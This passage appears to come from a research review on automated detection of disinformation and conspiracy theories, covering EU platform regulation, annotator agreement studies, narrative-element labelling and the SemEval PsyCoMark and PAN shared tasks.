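The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks (Watolla 2026, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*). The first overview says that many large platforms themselves reported actual or foreseeable harm to civic discourse from disinformation, according to *Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk*, an article by EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers. The second overview, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026),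 came out in July.

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is more specific, and the European Commission treats it as a benchmark for compliance with the Act. Since 1 July 2025, auditors have been able to check the largest platforms against the commitments they signed. Signatories agree to help develop structural indicators, which are measures of the overall problem, such as the prevalence of disinformation. They also agree to cooperate through a rapid response system during elections and crises, when the Commission can request special reports and data.

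However, the code is voluntary. As Euronews (2025) reported, the Commission cannot force a company to stay in it, and X has left. Monitors also depend on platforms for data, and even a sensitive detector cannot catch posts that the monitor does not receive. Science Feedback asked six platforms for random samples of public posts, and only LinkedIn supplied one. X rejected the request in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the Act's conditions.

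### Separating manipulation from criticism

Any detector that flags borderline political posts risks flagging a lot of ordinary criticism. In May 2026, Schneider and colleagues published a framework that tries to remove the criticism first and then groups what remains into narratives. They applied it to 1,255,895 posts from X, Reddit and Telegram, about 80 per cent of them in German. Two thirds were tweets that named members of the German parliament in the weeks before the February 2025 election. The framework has four steps:

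1. **Filter.** Qwen3.5, a reasoning model from 2026 (here the version with 122 billion parameters), reads each post. The prompt includes examples of campaign narratives and of legitimate criticism. The model keeps a post only if it matches a theme from a documented campaign, such as blaming migrants for instability. Its instructions exclude normal criticism of the government, doubts about policy and personal economic frustration.
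2. **Represent.** Another model turns each remaining post into a list of 4,096 numbers. Its instructions direct it to the narrative, intent and motive, so that posts with similar stories get similar numbers.
3. **Group.** The software compresses each list to five numbers and looks for dense clusters of at least 400 posts. It sets aside posts that fit no cluster as noise.
4. **Name.** A larger version of Qwen3.5 writes a one-sentence narrative for each cluster, with a core claim, an enemy and a manipulative angle.

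The method produced 41 clusters and left about 30 per cent of the filtered posts as noise. The 15,379 posts in the largest cluster accuse the government of deliberately endangering German children by letting in violent migrants and covering up their crimes. The researchers did not have to list the narratives in advance, so the method can find ones that no analyst has named. But the filter keeps only posts that resemble a known campaign, so it might discard an entirely new kind of narrative.

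To check the filter, one person labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts without seeing the model's answers. The reported precision of 66 per cent and recall of 92 per cent mean that this rater agreed with 66 of the flags and found six manipulative posts among the unflagged ones.

That recall figure is probably too high for the whole collection, where unflagged posts far outnumber flagged ones. If the filter keeps about a tenth of the posts, a share given in the paper, and 6 per cent of the rest should also have been kept, its recall is only about 55 per cent. Six posts are too few for a precise estimate. The check also replaced highly ambiguous posts with others, so it provides little evidence about the borderline texts for which monitors want high recall.

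One false positive came from a voter who would support a party only if its programme included "#Remigration", a slogan for sending migrants back to their countries of origin. The model linked this to campaigns that present migration as a threat to identity, but the rater considered it a private political opinion. The same rater found the model's reasoning sound in 95.5 per cent of all cases, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a flag is correct.

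Schneider and colleagues expect the grouping step to discard most false positives as noise. This should work for isolated posts, but 400 voters who demand remigration in similar words could form a cluster. The naming step might then make their posts look like part of a plot, because the model has to supply an enemy and a manipulative angle. According to one cluster's label, its posts portray the Green politician Robert Habeck as "deliberately destroying the German economy" through incompetence and double standards. Incompetence is an ordinary political complaint, and only the word "deliberately" suggests a plot. An analyst would have to read the posts to learn which charge the writers were making.

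### Reusing monitoring lists

The case for recall depends on flags having few consequences, but critics can object that this may not last. A government or platform could later use a list of flagged posts to punish or watch the people who wrote them. The law can change after a monitor has compiled the list. *The perils of legally defining disinformation* (2021) points out that EU policy treats disinformation as harmful but not illegal, while some member states have been making it illegal.

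The aims of monitoring can change too. The EEAS defines foreign information manipulation as "mostly non-illegal", yet in its 2026 threat report it announces a shift from diagnosis to impact, with sanctions and closer links to law enforcement. Science Feedback classes an account as low-credibility if it has shared at least two false or misleading posts. It also recommends that platforms not let accounts earn money if they repeatedly share misleading content. A platform that followed this advice would need a list of accounts similar to Science Feedback's, though Science Feedback does not propose using its own list this way.

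Even anonymous totals can lead to removals. Science Feedback wants regulators to use the prevalence of misinformation as a formal test of compliance. If regulators adopted a measure that included borderline posts, a platform could improve its score by deleting them, including those from cautious users who only asked a question.

Monitors can reply that these are reasons to restrict the use of flags, not to stop collecting them. The EEAS aims its new measures at the intermediaries, proxies and service providers behind influence operations. The code requires signatories to respect fundamental rights and act proportionately. Vistak and colleagues used public channels and no private user data. A monitor can also store weekly totals without account names, delete the posts after review, and require a fresh assessment under a stricter standard before anyone acts against a writer.

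This reply is convincing for trend counts, which don't require names. It is less convincing for early warning, because analysts often need to know who posted a story first and which accounts picked it up. A monitor's promise doesn't bind a government that later obtains the data, so deleting names protects people better than promising not to use them. If Schneider and colleagues had kept a list of the people behind the 100 flagged posts in their check, it could have included up to 34 people whose posts the rater did not consider manipulative, among them the voter who wanted remigration.

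## How far people agree on what counts as a conspiracy theory

A single rater decided which of Schneider and colleagues' flags were mistakes, and a second rater might have judged some of them differently. Every precision or recall figure depends on such judgements. If careful readers often disagree about the same text, there may be no stable category for a machine to learn.

### Agreement in six studies

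These studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa for two annotators and Fleiss' kappa for larger groups. Under a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

Some teams measured agreement while building a dataset, and others made agreement the subject of their study. Mompelat, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *How “Loco” is the LOCO Corpus?*, examined whether documents from conspiracy websites express conspiracy beliefs, using LOCO, an 88-million-word collection of documents from conspiracy and mainstream websites. Hemm, Kübler and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Serious?*, used LOCO's conspiracy documents to compare students with experts (researchers who had worked on conspiracy theories for at least two years). La Rocca, Corso and Pierri (2025), in *Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube*,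 ran several detectors on a random sample of videos and had people judge the videos on which the detectors disagreed.

| Study | Texts | Annotators | Training | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diab and colleagues, pilot | 50 Reddit posts | 5 coders | at least 4 hours of practice | 0.54 |
| Diab and colleagues, later rounds | 2 × 100 Reddit posts | the same coders, in two groups | discussion of the pilot | 0.65 and 0.74 between groups |
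| *Conspiracy Frame*, corpus | Telegram messages | 13 students, in pairs | introduction at a workshop | 0.41 (mean) |
| *Conspiracy Frame*, new channels | 250 Telegram messages | 10 students | second workshop session | 0.23 (mean) |
| Schlicht and colleagues | tweets on Ebola, Zika and monkeypox | 3 people with experience of such texts | written instructions and team discussions | 0.61, 0.64 and 0.58 |
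| La Rocca and colleagues | 87 disputed YouTube videos | 2 people | not reported | 0.33 |
| Mompelat and colleagues | 3 × 20 documents from conspiracy websites | 5 students | reading; new rules after round one | 0.47, 0.70 and 0.58 |
| Hemm and colleagues, students | 472 texts from conspiracy websites | 5 students | 11 practice texts | 0.10 |
| Hemm and colleagues, experts | 25 of the same texts | 4 experts | same scheme as the students | −0.12 |
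| Hemm and colleagues, experts again | 10 of the same texts | 6 experts | shorter scheme, clearer guidelines | 0.40 |

Kappa depends heavily on which texts people read, so the table isn't a ranking of teams. The 0.33 for YouTube comes from videos for which the software had already given conflicting results, and these were probably hard for people to classify too. The same two annotators would surely have agreed more often on a random sample of videos.

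Agreement also depends on which annotators are compared. In the pilot by Diab and colleagues, all five coders had the same training and read the same 50 posts, but kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.80, so a team with only two of them could have reported either figure.

In the later rounds, the coders first labelled the posts alone, then met in their groups and settled on a group label. The higher kappas from these rounds, 0.65 and 0.74, measure agreement between the two groups' labels. Discussion within each group would have removed many individual slips before the comparison, so two coders working alone might have agreed less.

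Schlicht and colleagues also scored their annotators as if they were detectors, treating one person's labels as the predictions and another's as the truth. The F1 was 0.61 for Ebola, 0.65 for Zika and 0.67 for monkeypox. If two people each called 150 of the 3,040 Ebola tweets conspiratorial, an F1 of 0.61 would mean that they had only about 92 of those tweets in common. They would still agree on 96 per cent of all the tweets, because nearly all of them are plainly not conspiratorial.

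### A firm centre and a loose edge

People generally agree on clear cases, and they seldom mistake ordinary news for conspiracy theory. Mompelat and colleagues gave their five students equal numbers of documents from mainstream and conspiracy websites, in three rounds. All five agreed on 57 of the 60 mainstream documents, but on only 35 of the 60 from conspiracy websites. People disagree about texts that come from suspicious sources or adopt a suspicious tone without clearly alleging a plot.

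One such document was about a lawsuit against the gun manufacturer Remington by families who had lost children in the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The writer attacks the lawsuit with leading questions and calls the agenda behind it "pretty obvious". After a discussion, the students agreed that the document expressed no belief in a conspiracy.

After the first round, Mompelat and colleagues added a rule that a document counts as a conspiracy theory only if specific expressions in it show a belief in a conspiracy. They also listed cues, such as capital letters and questions to the reader, that could support a decision but not justify it alone. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.47 to 0.70 on new Sandy Hook documents, then fell to 0.58 on documents about the coronavirus. Each round had only 20 documents, so some of these changes could be chance, but the results suggest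 that part of the disagreement was about the rules and that better rules can reduce it.

The new rule also excluded articles that only hint at a conspiracy, which a disinformation monitor would want to catch. One article reported that 35 properties in Sandy Hook had been transferred for no money on Christmas Day 2009. The property records did show this, but only because the computer system lacked some information. The article insinuates that somebody paid off the residents before a staged shooting, but it isn't conspiratorial under the new rule because it never expresses that belief. The annotators agreed more often partly because the category had become narrower.

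A high kappa within one team doesn't guarantee that another team, applying its own rules consistently, would put the same documents in the category. LOCO's creators checked 60 documents from conspiracy websites and judged 85 per cent of them correctly labelled. Mompelat and colleagues checked all of LOCO's documents from such websites on their two topics, and judged that only 62 per cent of those on Sandy Hook and 41 per cent of those on the coronavirus qualified. The comparison is rough because the samples cover different topics.

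### Experts do not settle it

In the results of Hemm and colleagues, experts seem to agree with each other less than students do, with a kappa of −0.12 for experts, which is worse than chance, and 0.10 for students. This suggests that the difficulty is not a lack of knowledge.

However, kappa can be very low despite nearly perfect agreement when almost every text gets the same label. In the first round by Mompelat and colleagues, all five students agreed on 18 of the 20 mainstream documents, and one student dissented on each of the other two. On average, two students agreed on 96 per cent of the documents. But 98 per cent of the labels were "no", and people who gave that many "no" labels at random would have agreed 96.08 per cent of the time. The students' agreement was therefore slightly below the level expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.02.

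Hemm and colleagues had the same problem in reverse, because all of their texts came from conspiracy websites. They therefore interpret the experts' negative kappa as reasonably high agreement. That seems generous, because if all four experts answered yes or no to every text, a kappa of −0.12 means that pairs of experts agreed, on average, on no more than about 79 per cent of the texts. Most of the experts also said they were only "pretty sure" about controversial items.

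For the last round, the team cut its twelve questions to three and clarified the guidelines. Six experts then reached a kappa of 0.40 on whether a text contained a conspiracy theory and 0.38 on whether it supported or debunked the theory. This is the best evidence on experts, but it comes from only ten texts, and the paper doesn't explain why Krippendorff's alpha is 0.83 where kappa is 0.40. Alpha also corrects for chance, and it should be almost equal to Fleiss' kappa when everyone gives a yes-or-no label to every text, as it is in the study by Mompelat and colleagues. It is therefore safer to conclude that experts still disagree than to say how much.

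### Same story, different verdict

The annotators of *Conspiracy Frame* had a mean kappa of only 0.41 on whether a message was conspiratorial. Yet when they marked the narrative elements in messages identified as conspiratorial, they agreed far better:

| Element | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Plan | 0.81 |
| Call to action | 0.75 |
| Out-group | 0.72 |
| Secret | 0.68 |
| In-group | 0.63 |

This is puzzling, because marking the right words looks like the harder job. One explanation is that readers usually agree on what the story is but disagree about whether it is sinister enough to count as a conspiracy theory. For example, two annotators reading the complaint that the council cut a bus route to help its friends could both mark the cut as the plan, the council as the out-group and the passengers as the in-group. One might still call it a conspiracy theory and the other a complaint about local politics.

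But the comparison isn't fair, because the span figures leave out the messages that annotators did not accept as conspiratorial. The remaining messages probably include most of the blatant ones, where the culprit and the plan are easy to find. To separate the two explanations, annotators would have to mark the elements in every message, whatever label they gave it. PsyCoMark's annotators marked both conspiratorial and non-conspiratorial text, so comparing their agreement on each would be a useful test.

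The second workshop session offers a slightly better comparison. Ten students labelled 250 messages from channels that were new to the study, and their mean kappa was 0.23. For another 250, they compared the spans marked by four language models and picked the best and the worst. Kappa was 0.69 for the best and 0.62 for the worst. The researchers suggest that agreement on the labels was low because the channels were unfamiliar and the session was about evaluating models. Both conditions also applied to the spans, so neither alone can explain the gap. But choosing among four ready-made answers is easy if one is obviously bad.

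People can also agree that a source is conspiratorial but disagree about spans within it. All the excerpts in *ConspirED* come from conspiracy articles, and agreement on where the traits of conspiratorial thinking appeared was 0.57. This was measured with gamma, which gives partial credit for overlapping spans and so isn't directly comparable with kappa. The two annotators mostly found the same passages and chose the same traits, but differed in how much text they marked. These differences matter little for a detector that only has to label the whole text.

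Together, these results make it likely that much of the disagreement is about the final verdict. That would limit how much marking narrative elements can improve a detector, because two people could accept every span it marked and still disagree about whether to flag the text.

### Knowledge, trust and politics

Some disagreements come from differences in what readers know. The three annotators who worked with Schlicht and colleagues struggled with short tweets about Ebola and Zika that were full of slang and obscure references. The monkeypox tweets were longer, but the annotators found it hard to tell conspiracy theories from political criticism, especially when the writer was ironic.

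Different teams could defend opposite labels for the same tweet. One monkeypox tweet says the World Health Organization has declared a global health crisis "just in time for the midterms". The team labelled it conspiratorial because it implies a hidden agenda, but accepted that it could also be legitimate criticism. Another tweet says Baltimore received only 60 doses of vaccine and ends "They want us to suffer." The team labelled it criticism, although it accuses the authorities of intending harm.

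Readers' trust in the source can also affect how they classify a text. One text that divided the experts in the study by Hemm and colleagues reports that the Canadian government compensated the daughter of a woman whom doctors in Montreal had subjected to MKULTRA experiments. Most of the article describes real events, but near the end it claims that the programme still exists under the name "Monarch programming". One expert described the difficulty as "a real thing that happened in language that's a bit bombastic". A reader who knows about MKULTRA may consider the article mostly accurate despite its strange ending, while one who distrusts the website may consider it a conspiracy theory even though it includes a true story.

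Annotators' political views probably affect their labels, but none of these studies tested this by comparing the labels of annotators with different views. Readers who dislike the party that the midterms tweet seems to accuse may find the tweet fair, while that party's supporters may find it paranoid. Hemm and colleagues cite research on the related task of labelling toxic language, in which annotators' beliefs and identities biased their labels. A simple direct test would be to recruit annotators from both sides and show them pairs of posts that differ only in which party they accuse.

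### The texts that benchmarks leave out

PsyCoMark's annotators, native English speakers recruited through the research platform Prolific, could answer "Can't tell", and often did. The trial release has 630 labels for conspiracy, 655 for no conspiracy and 361 for "Can't tell", or 22 per cent of the total. (There are 1,646 labels for about 1,000 texts, probably because more than one person labelled some of them.) In the full dataset, 18.1 per cent of the labels are "Can't tell".

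The official scoring leaves out texts labelled "Can't tell", so the score that Marhoefer and colleagues report covers only 608 texts. If that label was as common in the test set as in the whole dataset, about 134 more texts went unscored. A detector could flag all or none of them and get the same score. About 262 test texts would be labelled "Yes", so flagging all 134 could raise the number of flags by about half.

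Leaving out such texts is defensible in a competition, since no answer to them is clearly right. But people may read the score as a forecast of how the detector would do on Reddit, where nobody has removed the doubtful posts. Leaving them out also gives teams little reason to work on them. Carabas, Nacu and colleagues (2026), for example, trained their encoders on "Yes" and "No" only. For the three-label version of the task, their baseline was a zero-shot prompt to TinyLlama, a very small model that they did not train.

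Other datasets give doubtful texts an ordinary label, so users of the data cannot identify them. When three annotators vote, a two-to-one decision looks the same in the final data as a unanimous one. Even a unanimous vote can happen by chance. If readers in general split evenly over a text, three of them will agree a quarter of the time.

### What disagreement does to a score

Disagreement lowers the score of even an excellent detector. Suppose that a collection of 100 texts includes 10 that every reader would call conspiratorial, 70 that no reader would, and 20 on which readers split evenly. One annotator labels them all, and by chance calls half of the 20 borderline texts conspiratorial. A detector then classifies all 80 clear texts correctly. Its score depends on what it does with the rest:

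| Treatment of the 20 borderline texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags none | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| The detector flags all | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| The scoring leaves them out | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The detector makes no mistakes that readers would agree on, but its F1 could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. The low scores also look like the result of ordinary errors. In the first row, the ten missed texts count as false negatives, just as they would if they were blatant conspiracy theories.

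Researchers therefore need a human score to compare with a model's, and it isn't obvious which one to use. The best models in the study by Schlicht and colleagues scored about 0.65 on Ebola, 0.70 on Zika and 0.72 on monkeypox, slightly above the F1 between two annotators on each disease. But the researchers scored those models against the majority vote, which is less erratic than one person's labels and therefore easier to match. The annotators themselves scored 0.80 to 0.82 against the majority vote, but that comparison favours them because each annotator's own label counts towards the majority. Human performance is probably somewhere in between, so the best models may still be below it. A fairer test would score both the model and a separate annotator against the majority vote of three others.

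### Forced consensus or every label

One response to disagreement is to discuss each disputed text until everyone accepts a single label, as Diab and colleagues did in meetings where coders defended their choices. Discussion is good at correcting mistakes, such as when a coder misses a reference to the New World Order because they have never heard of it. The resulting labels are also easy to use, because standard training and scoring methods are designed for one label per text.

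Agreement after a discussion doesn't show that other readers would agree, because the group may have deferred to its most confident member. Hemm and colleagues also worry that very strict instructions lead annotators to guess what the researchers want instead of saying how they read the text. In the Reddit project, the team measured each coder's reliability by how well their original labels matched the final consensus, and the two most reliable coders then labelled the remaining 500 of the 750 posts. This made the labels more consistent, but most of them came from two people whose views were close to the group's.

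Hemm and colleagues recommend keeping every annotator's label and training models to predict how the answers will be distributed. Such a model might estimate that six readers in ten would call a post conspiratorial, whereas an ordinary detector's score reflects the model's confidence in a single right answer. Using the same labels, a platform could act only on posts that nine readers in ten would call conspiratorial, while a monitoring group could look at everything above three in ten.

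They go too far in holding that disagreement comes from the subject and is not a sign of an unclear annotation scheme. Agreement rose when Mompelat and colleagues clarified their rules, so some disagreement comes from poor instructions. Some must also come from tiredness or ignorance, and a dataset that keeps every label keeps those mistakes too. A model trained on it would learn to predict that some readers will miss the reference to the New World Order. That is useful for estimating how the public will read a post, but much less useful for finding out what its author meant.

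Keeping every label is also expensive, because reliably estimating the share of people who would call a post a conspiracy theory takes many readers per post. Ten readers per post would have required 7,500 labels for the Reddit dataset, compared with the roughly 2,250 that the coders produced. Even then, if the public were evenly split on a post, three or seven of the ten readers could easily call it a conspiracy theory.

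A team can combine these methods by having annotators label the texts independently, storing those labels, then discussing the disputed texts and storing the agreed label as well. The discussion corrects careless mistakes, and later users can see from the original labels which texts were disputed. This takes hardly any extra work for a team that already holds such meetings, since the independent labels exist before the discussion starts.

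## Whether narrative structure separates conspiracy theories from criticism and reporting

A news report can include a perpetrator, an action, a victim and harm without alleging a conspiracy. The PsyCoMark text about Germany and the EU's vaccines does so in one sentence. In the version that Marhoefer and colleagues reproduce, the annotators marked "Germany" as the actor, "upset" as the action, "other" (from "other EU member states") as the victim, "disproportionately" as the effect and "a" (from "a report") as the evidence. But nothing in the sentence suggests that Germany acted in secret or meant to hurt anyone.

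Texts with narrative elements but no conspiracy theory are common in PsyCoMark. Spanakis and colleagues report that about 4,000 of its roughly 4,100 texts have at least one marker, yet Marhoefer and colleagues report that 35.3 per cent are labelled "Yes". A detector that flagged every text with a marker would therefore flag almost all of them. Such texts are likely common partly because the dataset consists of submission statements, the summaries that Reddit users write when they share an article or video, and many of these probably retell the news.

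Requiring a text to contain every element of the narrative doesn't reliably separate conspiracy theories from criticism and reporting, because this would still include the sentence about Germany and would exclude many conspiratorial posts. Introne and colleagues count a text as a full conspiracy theory only if it contains all six of their elements, but Korenčić and colleagues object that a few elements can convey a conspiracy theory very strongly.

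### Four causes of false positives

The false positives that researchers describe have four main causes: criticism, reporting, sarcasm and links that the model invents. The examples in the table are made up.

| Cause | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | The water company dumped sewage in the river for years because fines were cheaper than new pipes, and our children got ill. | Secrecy |
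| Reporting | Police are looking into leaflets that accuse the water company of secretly drugging the town. | The author's support |
| Sarcasm | Yes, the water company is secretly drugging us. That's why my teenager sleeps until noon. | The author's support |
| Invented link | The council leader used to work for the water company. Bills go up in April. | A plan |

The complaint about sewage has a culprit, a motive and victims, but the writer doesn't say that the company hid what it was doing. A detector that required secrecy could exclude it. But if the writer added "and faked the test results", the complaint would allege a secret, harmful plan, and would count as a conspiracy theory under a definition that doesn't consider whether the claim is true. Some apparent errors of this kind are disagreements about the definition.

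Spanakis and colleagues call the second mistake the "Reporter Trap", in which a model flags a text for discussing a conspiracy theory when the writer is only reporting or debunking it. Marking the narrative elements can't prevent this, since an accurate report of a rumour contains all the rumour's elements. The useful clues are phrases that attribute the claim to somebody else, such as "leaflets that accuse".

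Sarcasm poses the same difficulty with fewer clues. The first sentence of the joke could be a sincere accusation, and the second is funny only to a reader who knows that teenagers sleep late anyway. Context-dependent irony remained one of the main weaknesses of Spanakis and colleagues' system. They suggest that giving it the rest of the thread or the user's earlier posts could help.

A model invents a link when it connects facts that the writer left unconnected. The post about the council leader may hint at a link, or it may just repeat two items from a local newsletter. Diab and colleagues, whose paper has "erroneous connections" in its title, found significant flaws in the reasoning of GPT-3.5 in 2023, such as its justification for flagging the complaint about peer review. Newer models also invent links, as Qwen3.5 did with the voter who demanded "remigration".

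In principle, a detector that looked for a stated plan and for secrecy could avoid many false positives caused by criticism and invented links. To avoid those caused by reporting and sarcasm, it would also have to identify the author's attitude to the story.

### The same elements in criticism

The PAN competition of 2024 tested whether software can tell conspiracy theories from criticism. It used 10,000 Telegram messages, half in English and half in Spanish, all of which opposed mainstream views of the pandemic, so a classifier gained little from recognising the subject or the opposition to official policy. For each language, teams trained their systems on 4,000 messages, and the organisers scored the systems on another 1,000.

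The annotators marked the same six elements in both kinds of message. The table shows some of the words they marked in the organisers' two examples.

| Element | Conspiratorial message | Critical message |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | "very evil beings" | Anthony Fauci |
| Facilitator | "the world governments ruled by their puppets" | "university hospitals" |
| Campaigner | "those awake already" | Martin Kulldorff |
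| Victim | "regular people" | "all nurses, doctors and other health care providers" |
| Objective | "destroying us" | "pushing vaccine mandates" |
| Negative effect | "the constant fear mongering" | "will be fired if they do not get a Covid vaccine" |

Both messages have an agent, but one is a hidden power and the other is a named official with a public job. The objectives differ in the same way. Most readers could guess which message was conspiratorial from the marked words, but not from a list of which elements each message contains.

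The counts for the whole collection support this. In English, agents make up 21 per cent of the marked spans in conspiratorial messages and 24 per cent in critical ones. Objectives make up 4 per cent in conspiratorial messages and 11 per cent in critical ones. In Spanish, the annotators marked 23 objectives in conspiratorial messages and 599 in critical ones. The figures for objectives are surprising, because many definitions of a conspiracy theory include a hidden goal. Critics may simply mention the stated goals of public policy more often than conspiracy theorists spell out the goals of the plotters. But the gap is so large that the published table may have the two rows swapped. In either case, the other five elements are common in both kinds of message, so their presence alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy theory.

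The relations between the elements may be more informative. In earlier work on the same messages, Korenčić and colleagues found more conflict between facilitators and campaigners in conspiratorial messages, and this conflict was associated with violent words and anger. A scheme that only records who appears in a message would not capture this conflict.

PAN attracted 82 teams, and entrants beat the organisers' baselines both in separating conspiracy theories from criticism and in marking the narrative elements. The baseline for the first task was a version of BERT fine-tuned on the messages, with no separate step for finding the elements. These results are good evidence that software can learn to tell the two apart, at least when both concern the pandemic and come from similar channels. They don't show whether it can also recognise neutral reporting, because PAN had only two classes and every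 message took a side.

### Labelling with and without the markers

Like PAN, PsyCoMark gave teams both labels and marked spans. Its organisers designed the labelling task to benefit from these spans, but teams could ignore them. The results therefore offer some evidence on whether narrative structure helps a classifier.

Finding the markers was very difficult. Spanakis and colleagues came tenth with a macro F1 of 0.21, less than 0.05 behind the winner, so the best system scored at most about 0.26. By contrast, the best system for labelling whole texts scored 0.89 in the unofficial ranking that Macko reproduces.

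The span scores understate the software's performance because the annotators' spans are sometimes oddly short. If a system marked "according to a report" as evidence in the sentence about Germany, only one of its four words would match the annotators' span, "a". Scoring required an overlap of at least half, so this would count as an error. Marhoefer and colleagues give a similar example, in which their system marked "April 5 statement" and the annotators marked only "statement".

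Other errors were more serious. In one text, the annotators marked "spilled the beans on the Mossad operation involving 'nuclear demolition'" as the action, but the system marked only the last two words, which leaves out what anyone did. The system found 68 per cent of the actors, but only 25 per cent of the spans it marked as actors were correct, so anyone using these spans to explain why a text was flagged would have to discard most of them.

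Several teams also tried adding features to their classifiers. Carabas, Nacu and colleagues (2026), in *psy detectives at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, compiled a word list from the marked spans to calculate features for each text. They found these features "transparent but weak" on their own, and much less accurate than fine-tuned encoders. Using the markers to relabel uncertain texts did not improve the results either. Rabehi, Plenk and Han (2026), in *Team Macaroni at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, added surface features of the language to an encoder and found no consistent benefit. Their features were not narrative elements, so this is only indirect evidence about structure.

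The table compares five teams. The scores are macro F1 on the official test set, and the labelling ranks come from Macko's unofficial list.

| Team | Marking spans | Labelling texts | Use of markers in labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko | did not enter | 0.78 (8th) | none |
| Marhoefer and colleagues | 0.23 (7th) | 0.77 (12th) | none |
| Rabehi and colleagues | 0.16 (18th) | 0.76 (20th) | surface features instead |
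| Carabas and colleagues | no score given | 0.75 (22nd) | tested as separate features |
| Spanakis and colleagues | 0.21 (10th) | 0.75 (24th) | included in the prompts |

The official ranks may differ from these. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2026 Task 10* that they came tenth in labelling, while Macko's list puts their team 28th.

The plain RoBERTa classifier from Marhoefer and colleagues did slightly better than the system whose prompts included the markers. How well a team marked spans also did not reliably predict how well it labelled texts. Rabehi and colleagues were well behind Spanakis and colleagues on spans but slightly ahead on labels. These comparisons are rough because the teams used different models. Macko's list contains only names and scores, so it does not show what the top three teams did.

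The organisers make a more direct comparison in PsyCoMark's *Baselines & Evaluation*, using two versions of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The first, trained only to label texts, had an F1 of about 0.63. The second also had special tokens for the markers, so that it could learn the two tasks together, and did slightly better, at about 0.67. Marhoefer and colleagues' much larger encoder scored 0.77 without markers, so choosing a stronger model probably helps more than adding markers to a weak one.

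The markers might add so little because a fine-tuned encoder already receives every word that the annotators marked, and it can learn that "they want us to believe" matters without a separate label. Explicit markers should help most when the encoder is small or there are few training examples, which fits the result for DistilBERT.

The markers might also help more if software could find them reliably. A team could test this by training the same encoder three times: without spans, with the spans that software found, and with the annotators' spans. If even the annotators' spans made no difference, the elements would add nothing that the encoder couldn't learn from the text. That conclusion would apply only to PsyCoMark's five elements, which do not include secrecy.

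### Counterexamples, jurors and a judge

Spanakis and colleagues designed their system specifically to avoid the Reporter Trap. They used GPT-5.2, with submissions between October 2025 and January 2026, and did not fine-tune it. The system labels a text in five steps:

1. GPT-5.2 marks the narrative elements. For each span, it has to justify the label and argue against another label that might seem to fit, such as "victim" for an actor. It then criticises and corrects its own list, and an ordinary program locates the words in the text.
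2. A search program retrieves labelled examples to include in the prompts. Besides conspiratorial texts, it looks for "hard negatives", which are non-conspiratorial texts that nevertheless contain markers. The sentence about Germany would be one. The examples come with short reasons in the style of court decisions, such as "Acquitted because the text attributes claims without endorsement".
3. Another program counts certain words and punctuation marks. If more than 3.5 per cent of the words are attributions such as "claimed" or "reported", it adds a warning that the text may be journalism. It also looks for text in capitals and for many questions combined with words such as "maybe".
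4. GPT-5.2 answers four separate prompts, which the researchers call jurors. The Prosecutor prompt is for evidence that the author endorses a conspiracy theory, and the Defense Attorney prompt is for signs of reporting, debunking or satire. The Literalist prompt covers what the text literally states, and the Stance Profiler prompt covers the author's certainty and framing. Each answer consists of a verdict, a confidence score and evidence from the text.
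5. In a final prompt, the judge, GPT-5.2 weighs the four verdicts and the warnings. If the evidence is ambiguous or contradictory, the judge's rules favour "not conspiratorial".

The retrieved counterexamples are a sensible response to the Reporter Trap. If all the retrieved texts about poisoned water were conspiratorial, the model could easily label any text on that subject as conspiratorial. A news report with the same actors and accusations gives it an example on the same subject with a different label.

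The word count is much cruder. The reporter's post about the water leaflets has 28 words, so the single word "claim" makes up 3.6 per cent of it and would barely trigger the warning, if the program counts "claim" as well as "claimed". But a believer who wrote "My sources said the water company is drugging us" would trigger it too, and the neighbour's joke about the bin collection would not. The count is a reasonable warning for the judge, but it would be a poor rule for deciding the label.

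Each of the four jurors answers without access to the others' answers, so one early mistake doesn't influence the rest. But all four are GPT-5.2 with different instructions, so if the model lacks the context to recognize a joke, all four answers may contain the same error.

On the development set of 100 texts, GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 of 0.53 with a single zero-shot prompt and 0.79 with the full system. The full system scored 0.75 on the 938 texts of the official test set. Spanakis and colleagues give no test score for the single prompt, so the size of the improvement on new texts is unknown. It is probably smaller than on the development set, because they also used that set to improve the wording of their prompts.

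They removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, but the development set is too small for firm conclusions. Adding the hard negatives lowered the false positive rate from 16 to 8 per cent. The set has 50 texts labelled "No", so if the rate covers all of them, that is a drop from eight false positives to four. Replacing a majority vote with the judge raised accuracy from 77.9 to 80.5 per cent, or two more correct answers on the 77 texts with a clear label. The results are also hard to combine, since the F1 with the judge is 0.68 in this comparison but 0.795 for the full system in another.

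These comparisons don't show what the narrative elements contributed, because the researchers removed individual jurors, the judge and the hard negatives but did not report running the jury without the markers. The system may work mainly because of the counterexamples and the separate search for evidence against endorsement, neither of which requires giving the jurors the markers.

The system also takes much more computation than the single prompt. The jury and judge use about 12,600 tokens per text, 7.6 times as many, and take 29 seconds instead of 5. Marking the elements takes another 8,000 tokens, for a total of about 12 times as many as the single prompt. Macko's small DeBERTa encoder also scored 0.75 on the test set. For a team with several thousand labelled texts, the encoder is clearly the better choice for labelling posts in bulk. The jury makes more sense for a few difficult posts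 that somebody will review anyway, since its answers include arguments for and against the flag.

### Examples and frames in the prompt

*Conspiracy Frame* tested structure differently, by comparing three prompts on two sizes of Llama 3.3, a model family from 2024. All three prompts were based on the same theory of conspiracy narratives. One was zero-shot, one was few-shot, and one was frame-guided, meaning it also included information from FrameNet, a database of the situations that words evoke.

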